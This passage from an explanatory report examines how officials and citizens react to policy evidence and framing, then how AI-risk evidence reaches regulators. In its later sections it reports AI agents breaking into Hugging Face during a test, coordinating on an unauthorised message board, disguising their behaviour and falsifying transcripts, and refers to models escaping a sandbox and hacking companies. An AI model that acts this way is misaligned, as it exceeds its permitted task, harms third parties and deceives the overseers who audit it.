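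Extra evidence did not make citizens more biased, but the researchers found no significant difference between citizens and politicians in how they reacted to the extra rows. If the two versions of the task are pooled, the difference between the groups with five rows is a little over twice its standard error, by a rough calculation. There is no clear difference with three rows. Politicians may be more resistant to large amounts of evidence, but this is not yet established and needs to be tested again.

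Baekgaard and colleagues suggest several reasons why more evidence might not help. A longer list of unwelcome results may be more uncomfortable to accept, or people may cope with too many figures by picking out the ones they like. People who think harder about a table may also find better arguments for their own side.

### Asking politicians to justify their answers

Christensen and Moynihan (2024), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested a possible remedy on Danish councillors and citizens. Earlier studies had found that people judge evidence more carefully when they have to explain their conclusions. In this experiment, participants compared satisfaction with a public and a private supplier of elder care. The researchers told some of them that they would have to write an argument they could use in a discussion with someone who thought the other supplier was better.

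| Group | Had to justify the answer | Correct when the figures were most unwelcome | Correct when they were most welcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | No | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Politicians | Yes | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Public | No | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public | Yes | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

Having to justify an answer increased the politicians' bias and seemed to reduce the public's. The difference between these two effects is statistically significant, at about 2.6 times its standard error by a rough calculation. This is the best evidence that politicians and the public handle unwelcome evidence differently.

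This is still only one experiment, and the result for each group is less certain than the difference between them. The increase among politicians was only just significant, and the decrease among the public was not quite significant (p = 0.09). The decrease was weaker still when the researchers included people who had failed an attention check, but the difference between the groups remained significant.

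The experiment also doesn't show that politicians are more biased than the public overall. Without the requirement, they were somewhat less biased, although the difference could be due to chance. The requirement made them about as biased as citizens who did not have to justify anything.

Christensen and Moynihan suspect that politicians learn on the job to defend their positions, because voters and colleagues punish them for inconsistency. The requirement increased bias among councillors who had been in office for at least five years but had no clear effect on those elected the year before. Experienced councillors also tended to cite the satisfaction figures when they liked them, and other considerations, such as fairness, when they didn't. Bias fell most among the citizens most interested in politics, which counts against the alternative explanation that people who care strongly about politics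 are more likely to become politicians. The researchers explored these patterns after the main analysis and advise caution about them.

Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the politicians' bias. In a separate experiment on schools, councillors who had to justify their answer spent 21% longer looking at the information, and citizens who had to do so spent 15% longer.

However, the wording of the requirement may matter. Participants were asked what they would emphasise to persuade an opponent, which invited them to argue a case. Asking councillors to show how they had worked out the answer might have had a different effect. The same difference could explain why discussion seemed to help the DfID economists, who were solving a problem with a colleague and had no public position to defend.

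### How far officials move towards new evidence

Officials can respond quite differently when researchers ask for a forecast instead of a judgement. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, how much an early childhood programme would improve children's test scores in their area. The officials could then spend prize-draw tickets on the result of a real study. They offered an average of 45 of their 100 tickets, worth roughly $36, so most seem to have wanted to know the answer.

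After seeing a study's result, the officials moved their forecasts about a third of the way towards it on average. For example, a mayor who expected a gain of 6 points and then read about a study that found 3 would lower the forecast to 5. About 28% gave the same forecast as before, although some may have changed their minds by too little for the answer scale to record. The researchers found no sign that officials gave more weight to results that confirmed their expectations.

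Whether a third of the way is enough depends on how reliable the study is and how sure the official was beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining old beliefs with new evidence, gives

*new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)*

where *k* is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the study's variance. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds a rise of 4 points. If the study's standard error is 1, *k* is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and the official should move to 3. If it is 3, *k* is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and the official should move only to 2.2.

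For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers, recruiting them through workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank and at the two banks' headquarters. Participants said what they expected from a programme, saw results that were better or worse than that, and then gave new estimates. They changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad news, and took too little account of how wide the confidence intervals were.

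These two biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule implies, and to be too sure of it. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes. But the biases did not differ significantly between the groups. The study included only about 80 policymakers, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

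Participants took more account of a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. Even when they see the sample size, officials may not adjust enough. The Brazilian officials gave larger studies more weight, but the increase was much smaller than Bayes' rule implies.

### From changing beliefs to changing policy

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested whether research changes what governments do. They invited 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a conference to a 45-minute session about trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had increased payment. When the researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of those in the comparison group were using reminders. Attending the session raised the likelihood that a municipality used them by about 10 percentage points.

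That estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. It applies only to the 38% of invited mayors who attended, so the increase across all invited mayors was about 4 points. Tax officials gave much the same answers as mayors, which makes it less likely that the mayors were just saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

This experiment had no public sample, since citizens can't adopt a tax policy. Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, make a more direct comparison using a disappointing result. They had helped the Illinois treasurer's office test whether deposits of $10 to $100 would persuade people to open college savings accounts. In the pilot, 7,500 emails went out and four people opened an account.

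Briscese and List then surveyed 143 people registered for a conference of state treasury staff and 1,200 members of the public. Both groups greatly overestimated how many people would open an account if offered no deposit. Officials predicted 5% and the public predicted 8%, but only one person in 1,875 did. In both groups, participants who saw the pilot's results lowered their forecasts for a larger trial and moved money in an imaginary budget from expanding the scheme to testing other ideas.

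Briscese and List report that officials who had seen the results rated their interest in a meeting about running more experiments at 60%, compared with 67% among those who hadn't (p = 0.09). The public's support for policy experiments did not change. The researchers interpret this difference as officials becoming averse to experiments after disappointing results.

The evidence for such a gap is weak. The fall among officials could be due to chance, and the two groups answered different questions. Officials decided whether to give up time for a meeting, while citizens were only asked whether they approved of experiments in general. The officials also wanted to spend more of the imaginary budget on new trials, which suggests that they had not turned against experiments.

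### Why some evidence persuades officials

The strongest explanation for the different results is that some subjects are more politically divisive than others. Researchers tested this by changing only the labels in a table. Councillors' attitudes affected how they read the table when it compared public and private schools, but not when it compared schools A and B. A mayor who overestimates a preschool programme's effect has no party position to defend and can lower the estimate without embarrassment. The source of the evidence may matter too. Briscese and List cite research by Garcia-Hombrados and colleagues in which politicians responded more to findings from a source that shared their ideology.

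How stubborn officials appear also depends on the kind of answer researchers ask for. Suppose a councillor thinks satisfaction is 15 points higher in public schools, and a study finds it 7 points higher in private ones. If the councillor moved a third of the way towards the study's finding, they would still think public schools were ahead by about 8 points. A forecasting study would count this as a substantial change of mind. But if the researchers only asked which kind of school was better, the councillor would give the same answer as before.

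How difficult a change is to make probably matters as well, although no study here varied it. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and not obviously politically sensitive. Ending a programme is harder, since officials may have to admit that it failed. In the savings survey, officials whose organisations often used small deposits seemed less persuaded that the deposits don't work. They may have been defending their programmes, or they may have known of other evidence.

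Officials may also have good reason to fear publishing a failure. When Briscese and List showed citizens the disappointing results, their trust in the competence and integrity of their state treasurer's office fell. A short explanation of why such trials are useful reduced the loss of trust in the office's competence, but not in its integrity.

Finally, the mayors who attended the tax session knew what to do next. They saw a template for the letter and a list of features that had worked, and took home a summary they could pass to their tax staff. Someone who learns that savings deposits don't work still has to find something better. The Brazilian experiment can't separate the effect of the evidence from that of the practical help, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that simply recommending the letters might have worked as well.

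## What has been measured about officials' responses to AI risk?

No published experiment seems to have given officials and citizens the same randomised messages about AI risk, so nobody has measured whether wording affects one group more than the other. Researchers have tested which emails about AI catch state legislators' attention and have surveyed officials and the public separately. In the United States, most local officials and most citizens want AI regulated.

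### Emails to state legislators

The most direct test took place in late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. Working with an AI think tank, Schiff and Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators to invite them to a webinar on AI policy. They sent each legislator one of six versions at random. There were three types of email: one told a story, one gave expert information with a fact sheet, and one only described the think tank. Each type had two versions, one stressing economic and international competition and the other stressing social and ethical effects. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

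The researchers counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. The resulting paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that engagement was 34% higher with stories and 28% higher with expert information than with the email about the think tank. Legislators engaged about equally with the competition and ethics versions, whatever their party.

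These are relative increases, so the absolute effects may be small. If 5% of legislators had engaged with the email about the think tank, about 6.4% would have engaged with expert information and 6.7% with a story. With about 2,400 legislators receiving each kind of email, the margin of error for the difference between stories and expert information would be 1.4 percentage points, as large as the effect of expert information. The experiment shows that both approaches attract attention, but one could still be noticeably better than the other.

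A click is also weak evidence of how someone judges a risk. A legislator might follow a link out of curiosity or to look for arguments against regulation, and one who already worries about AI might skip an introductory webinar. The researchers did not count how many emails were opened, which would be weaker evidence still. Stories could attract attention but persuade poorly, as the trial of briefs on zoning suggests. Because the emails were about competition and ethics, they don't show how legislators would react to a warning of catastrophe.

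Legislators engaged much more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this, because legislators with the least access to information may need it most. But legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were also more likely to engage, so the outreach reached some newcomers to the subject. The researchers could not randomise a legislature's resources or whether its state had passed AI laws, and well-staffed offices may simply have more people to read email.

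### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release.

| Opinion | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
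| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation has a margin of error of about 6 points, so chance can't explain it. Hatz and colleagues note that other events in those months may have contributed. If ChatGPT was the main cause, officials were responding to new information about what AI could do rather than to a new description of the same facts.

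Most officials expected AI to increase surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%) and political polarisation (59%) between 2025 and 2050, and 48% expected it to reduce local jobs. They were less sure about the largest dangers, with 24% saying they didn't know how AI would affect the probability of a war between great powers. About half (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about policy than about AI's likely effects. Convincing officials of both parties that a danger is real might therefore not bring them closer to agreeing on a law.

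### More recent surveys of officials

Surveys since 2023 have been smaller or narrower. The most relevant to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) is by the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, which surveyed 111 current and former American national security officials and other experts between April and July 2026. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that most expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, within a few years. Seventy percent thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons. One of the project's experts said this was more agreement than she usually found among people who build biological AI models.

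Over half of the group also put the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI "at or above" the level they considered acceptable. That includes anyone who thought the risk was exactly at that level, so it doesn't show that over half found the risk too high. The sample isn't representative of officials, since 93% had already worked on AI policy. The experts at the launch included a member of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

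Other surveys have asked who should regulate AI. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a March poll that 40 members of the Ohio legislature answered. Federal regulation was favored by 73% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans, and state regulation by 7% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans. These percentages imply that only 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans replied, but the 45-point gap in support for federal regulation is still about three times its standard error.

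Congressional aides seemed to show no such divide. In a poll covered by HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57% favoured a combination of federal and state rules, with almost identical shares in the two parties. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported the result in February. Part of the contrast may come from the answer options, since the aides could choose a "reasonable combination", an appealing compromise that doesn't appear among the Ohio results. HillFaith does not say how many aides took part.

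Evidence from other countries is more limited. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* describes a YouGov survey of just over 100 British MPs from about 2023, in which 44% felt more optimistic than pessimistic about AI and 27% felt the reverse. The survey predates most of the systems that now worry security officials.

Officials mean many things by "AI risk". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a congressional roundtable in April at which members raised fears about sensitive government data in chatbots, pornographic images of real people, and AI systems that refuse to let soldiers use lethal force. Two members who both answer "very concerned" in a survey might therefore want quite different laws. Official documents are more specific, and *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the risks named in state committees' reports with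 those in the research literature. But a report contains only what a committee agreed to publish, so it can't show how each member would have reacted to different wording.

### How AI becomes a party issue

Danish councillors misread figures about schools mainly when the labels were politically divisive. American officials may therefore be less likely to judge evidence about AI on its merits if the subject becomes more partisan.

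Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied the period before the parties had settled positions on AI. They surveyed the state legislators who had received the earlier emails, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, about 2% of those invited. They also studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support in both parties between 2019 and 2022, even for regulation, which usually divides them.

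Jacobson and colleagues attribute this partly to the novelty of AI. Advocates could choose the policy area where they presented a proposal, a strategy the researchers call "subsystem shopping". For example, someone worried about biased algorithms might propose a rule for insurance pricing, where the parties have clashed less than they have over policing. Advocates also relied on academics whom both parties trusted. Cooperation became harder as AI became more closely tied to issues that already divided the parties, lobbying became better organised, and legislators moved from studying AI to considering stricter rules.

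Emphasis barely affected clicks in the email experiment, but it could still matter a great deal. Presenting AI as a matter of racial justice or of competition with China may attract equal attention and still affect which legislators support the resulting bill.

Politicians may also follow the public in which aspects of AI they stress. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined about 4.9 million tweets about AI by the public and 1,477 by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. The table shows how often each group stressed three aspects of AI.

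| Emphasis | Public messages | Messages by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation and the economy | 19% | 28% |
| Ethics and social effects | 5% | 28% |
| International competition | 4% | 13% |

When the public paid more attention to AI, Congress tended to pay more attention soon afterwards. The same was true of AI's economic side, but not its ethical side. Congress raised ethics far more often than the public did, but members still posted fewer than three messages a week about it, so a modest influence would have been hard to detect. Schiff also cautions that the method can't firmly establish that the public caused the changes in Congress.

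AI still seems to divide American voters less than most political subjects. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports on an early 2026 survey that asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue tested. The gaps for immigration, inflation and the economy were about 75 points.

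Before the November 2026 congressional elections, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled voters in closely contested seats. Its *New Polling* found that 81% of those in toss-up House districts preferred AI "guardrails" and 8% preferred no regulation. Support for guardrails was just as high in states with competitive Senate races. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters thought federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent. Neither poll shows that AI would decide anyone's vote, because people can consider an issue urgent and still choose a candidate on other grounds.

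### Can these surveys be compared with public opinion?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320, nearly all the same people, in June and July. According to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 39% of the summer respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, and 18% expected a positive one. Sixty-eight percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans). People were most pessimistic about privacy (69% expected a negative effect), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%).

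The public's fears about privacy and jobs resemble those the local officials reported in 2022 and 2023. But the two groups answered different questions up to four years apart, so the numbers can't show which group is more worried.

ICMA, an association for local government managers, cites a January 2025 survey of 2,000 people in which 63% of state and local employees were only slightly or not at all concerned about AI replacing their job function. That leaves about 37% who were at least moderately concerned. In the Annenberg survey, conducted more than a year later, a similar share of employed people (41%) were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

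Lawmakers may be more divided by party than voters over who should regulate AI. In the Annenberg centre's spring survey, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead. That gap is 10 points, compared with 45 among the Ohio legislators. But Ohio is only one state, and its Republican legislators may prefer to keep the decision for themselves because their party controls the legislature.

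### Mobilising people and informing them

Much of the research on how to talk to the public about AI risk comes from organisations that want people to demand regulation. They often test whether a message makes people want to act, which is different from testing whether it helps them understand a risk.

The difference is clearest for warnings of human extinction. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a poll that July for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But when Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested which messages would mobilise people, extinction came last (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025).

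Researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while participants were more likely to pick those about inequality, mental health and extinction as the least compelling.

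This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if people find all six convincing. The ranking also depends on how well the researchers wrote each message. A single unpopular message about AI therapy lowered the average for mental health. There were only three messages about extinction, so a better one might have changed that result too. Participants didn't actually sign a petition or contact a representative.

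Trippenbach and colleagues, who include staff from campaigning organisations, argue openly for mobilising the public around everyday harms, which they think would create political demand for measures that also reduce larger risks. It might, but a voter who writes to a representative about chatbots and children has not learned anything about the chance of a catastrophe. The representative may respond with a law on children's chatbots without regulating frontier models.

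An experiment suggests that changing people's policy opinions is easier than getting them to act. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about how AI and automation would affect the economy, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

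| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention | Change in share mentioning job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |

The statements moved opinions in the expected directions, but none made people more willing to act. The optimistic and balanced ones reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition on Change.org, but only about 3% did. Campaigners who rely on stated intentions could therefore badly overestimate how many people a message will mobilise. The statements were about the economy, so a warning about a dangerous AI system might have different effects.

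*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies communication, tested whether messages improve understanding. Its three large survey experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023 and covered bias in AI systems. In a pilot, 250 people answered questions about AI, read a definition of it as a process for finding patterns in data, and then did better on the same questions. Everyone read some version of this definition, so part of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

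Better answers on such a test might not help people judge frontier risks. The researchers counted it as progress when people thought of AI less as an autonomous entity. This change may correct a misunderstanding about a credit-scoring algorithm, but someone who thinks of AI only as pattern-finding could find it harder to imagine an AI agent acting against its instructions.

The newest public research is a set of focus groups from July and August 2026, described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. The July script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which persuaded liberals but not conservatives. The August script instead described a real incident involving an AI system, and participants in both groups found catastrophic risks more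 plausible.

Engagious made other changes to the script at the same time, such as acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction. It also did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. The firm does not name a sponsor or report the number of participants, but it calls the script for regulation "pro-safety" and the one against it the "opposition script". In July, participants supported the six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Campaigners could therefore win support for a rule without persuading people of the danger it addresses.

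### Asking politicians to endorse a warning

ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, began briefing British parliamentarians on the risk of extinction from AI in December 2024. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that 125 members of the Westminster and devolved legislatures had signed the group's statement by May 2026. About 48.5% of politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. A Labour MP also introduced a bill on superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, although such bills rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

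The figures don't show that politicians respond better than the public to warnings of extinction, because the groups did different tasks. The politicians could question a specialist and then accept or refuse a statement, while Trippenbach and colleagues' participants ranked short messages against each other. When American voters could simply agree or disagree, 70% agreed that extinction risk should be a priority. But they gave up nothing by agreeing, whereas a politician who signs takes a public position.

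The 48.5% also applies only to politicians who accepted a meeting, and nobody knows how many would have signed after reading the statement by email. ControlAI's statement mentions extinction, national security and the benefits of specialised AI, so it's unclear which argument persuaded those who signed. The people who compiled the figures belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they declare as a potential conflict of interest.

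ControlAI could learn more by opening a random half of its meetings with extinction and the other half with national security. With 160 meetings, roughly as many as it has held, the margin of error for the difference in signing rates would be about 15 percentage points, so the test could detect a large advantage for one argument but not a moderate one.

### What a paired experiment on AI would need

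Of the existing studies of state legislators, the email experiment included nearly every legislator but measured only attention, while the survey measured opinions but reached only 2% of legislators.

Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement raised the public's support for intervention by 6.7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size among officials, researchers would need about 1,500 of them, half of whom would read the statement. That number equals a fifth of all US state legislators. Showing that officials and the public respond differently could require even more officials.

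Local officials would be easier to study in an experiment because there are so many of them. CivicPulse, a research organisation, surveyed 1,399 in autumn 2025, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. It asked about AI as a tool for local government, but a survey of that size could also test randomised messages. Researchers could give officials and a sample of the public the same expert estimate of the chance of a serious AI accident, in words for half of each group and as a percentage for the rest. They could then ask everyone how likely they thought the accident was and which safety measures they would support, to distinguish a change in understanding from a change in willingness to act.

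## What does this imply for how evidence about frontier AI risks reaches regulators?

Regulators rarely see the raw results of an AI safety test. Developers, government institutes, legislative staff and reporters summarise them first, and any of them can leave out the failure rate, the uncertainty or the test conditions. Because MPs respond to gain and loss wording about as much as citizens do, advisers should assume that the wording of a summary can affect decisions. Nobody seems to have tested a complete format for AI risk briefings with officials, so most advice on how to write one comes from research on other subjects.

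### From the laboratory to the regulator

The developer usually runs the first tests and writes the first account of them. California's SB 53 sets rules for these accounts. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks in a public transparency report and regularly tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about risks from models they use internally. According to a California Assembly summary of amendments to the bill, the reports on internal use are confidential, so most legislators and outside experts can't check them.

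Governments also have their own sources of evidence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test some models themselves. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the research for governments without recommending particular policies.

Regulators learn about incidents differently, through reports from developers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but don't have to tell the public. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks signatories to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

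California's rule leaves out some security incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a state official told a hearing the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law mostly covers incidents that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running.

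A regulator who receives no incident reports can't conclude that there were no incidents. Near misses are especially useful for judging the risk of rare disasters because they happen more often, but legislators narrowed some of SB 53's categories to incidents that cause harm. Other evidence has come out by chance or through voluntary disclosure. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Google didn't disclose that its model had hacked three companies until a newspaper asked about it. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

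### What the summaries leave out

Reports sometimes replace a test's numbers with a verbal description. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, writes that tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek "far more vulnerable" to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) than similar American ones. That sentence gives no failure rates, so a legislator can't tell from it whether the gap was 2% against 0.2% or 90% against 5%, and the two cases might call for quite different responses.

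An estimate can also reach regulators without its margin of error or the total from which the count was taken. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board during the Hugging Face incident, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It says OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands" of agents, but METR's president told senators the total was about 10,000, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). The two totals may count different sets of agents.

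The choice of total makes a great difference to how common the behaviour seems.

| Total | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| 1,200 agents on the message board | 58% |
| 10,000 agents launched | 7% |
| 30,000 agents launched (one reading of "tens of thousands") | 2% |

The first figure is most relevant to how agents behave once they are in contact with agents that are cheating. The other two are closer to the chance that any one agent ends up in an attack. If a briefing includes only the statement "700 agents attacked a company", readers have to guess what total to compare that number with.

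METR also warns that it had to rely heavily on often-unreliable AI agents to analyse its data. It estimates that agents successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Liu's article mentions the agents' attempts to disguise their behaviour but not how often they succeeded. Short news stories normally omit such details, and the senators may have heard more, but a staff member who relied on the article would not see this estimate.

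Evidence about many incidents can also reach legislators as a single anecdote. METR had records of dozens of incidents, but the main example at the Senate hearing was the Hugging Face break-in. Even with all of those records, regulators couldn't calculate how often such incidents happen, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tests the companies ran.

Some framing happens before any official is involved. OpenAI decided which dates and questions METR could investigate, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it also edited the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and was conscious that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions, and its disclosure of these influences lets readers take them into account.

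The limits on METR's scope may matter more than the edits. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company handled the incident, so the main independent account is about what the agents did. Some industry critics blame such incidents on companies' poor security. An official who reads mostly about agents evading control may want limits on what AI can do, while one who reads mostly about security lapses may want to make companies pay for the damage. This is emphasis framing, because both descriptions can be accurate.

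### Parents' testimony and the Hugging Face break-in

In September 2025, three parents told a Senate subcommittee that chatbots had harmed their children. One was Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April. Raine testified that ChatGPT had isolated Adam from his family and encouraged his suicidal thoughts (Raine, 2025, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). The hearing also had two expert witnesses, one from the American Psychological Association and one from the child-safety group Common Sense Media (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

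Raine also testified that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. That count doesn't separate encouragement from referrals to a helpline, which Raine said ChatGPT also gave. The messages he quoted are much clearer evidence of what went wrong, although they can't show how often it happens to other users.

Raine also cited an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves. The estimate doesn't measure how many deaths the chatbot causes. About 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or 14,000 a week. If a tenth of them used ChatGPT, about 1,400 users would die by suicide each week even if the chatbot had no effect. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how many of those people would have lived without the chatbot, and how many others it helped.

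Legislators acted on the subject in the following months. On 30 April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, while bereaved parents watched (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). By June, 11 states had passed laws on chatbots, according to the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026). In August, a Senate panel also voted on four proposals on children's online safety, including harms from chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

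Officials also responded quickly to the break-in, although there was no bereaved family or injured person to testify about it. By mid-August, 51 House Democrats had signed letters demanding explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI developer (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). California's attorney general announced an investigation. In September, *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported a Republican-led Senate investigation, and a Senate subcommittee held its hearing about ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

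So officials don't need a named victim to act on an AI risk. They responded to chatbots with more new laws and to the break-in with more investigations, but legislators had also had much longer to work on chatbots.

### Why these cases don't prove a framing effect

Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* says that families' testimony drove the committee's 22–0 vote. The testimony may well have helped. Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal thanked the parents at the vote for their leadership and bravery, according to his office. But his thanks don't show how he would have voted without them, and the result could also have had several other causes.

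The parents' testimony may have been a result of senators' interest in online harms to children as well as a cause of it. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that the subcommittee that heard the parents had spent much of that Congress on the subject. Its chairman, Republican senator Josh Hawley, sponsored the GUARD Act. He also chaired the subcommittee that held the hearing on the break-in, where he argued that AI companies should pay for damage their systems cause. He seems to have wanted tougher rules in both cases, whether or not there was a victim.

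Senators also faced organised pressure. More than 400 parents wrote to the committee before the vote, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026), and a senator could have voted for the bill to avoid disappointing them.

Other political conditions also favoured rules on chatbots. The Trump administration had asked Congress not to override state rules protecting children from chatbots (MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026)). McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were helping to write these laws while seeking exemptions for some of their products. Their involvement may have softened their opposition. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that legislators reflexively try to protect children from every new technology.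 If so, many of these bills might have appeared even without testimony.

The break-in had its own political advantage, because the company involved wanted more regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

Above all, one case was about children's deaths and the other about unauthorised access to a company's computers, so officials could reasonably treat them differently however anyone described them. Both also gave officials new information. In 2024, eight members of Congress had called the dangers behind an earlier California AI bill "hypothetical", which was harder to say after the break-in. Even so, two of them told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing that bill, and one of the two, Ro Khanna, said federal regulation would be better.

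Researchers could measure a framing effect by giving two groups of legislative staff the same facts about the break-in in a different order. One group's account would begin with one affected employee at Hugging Face, and the other's with the number of agents.

### Three failures in 200 tests

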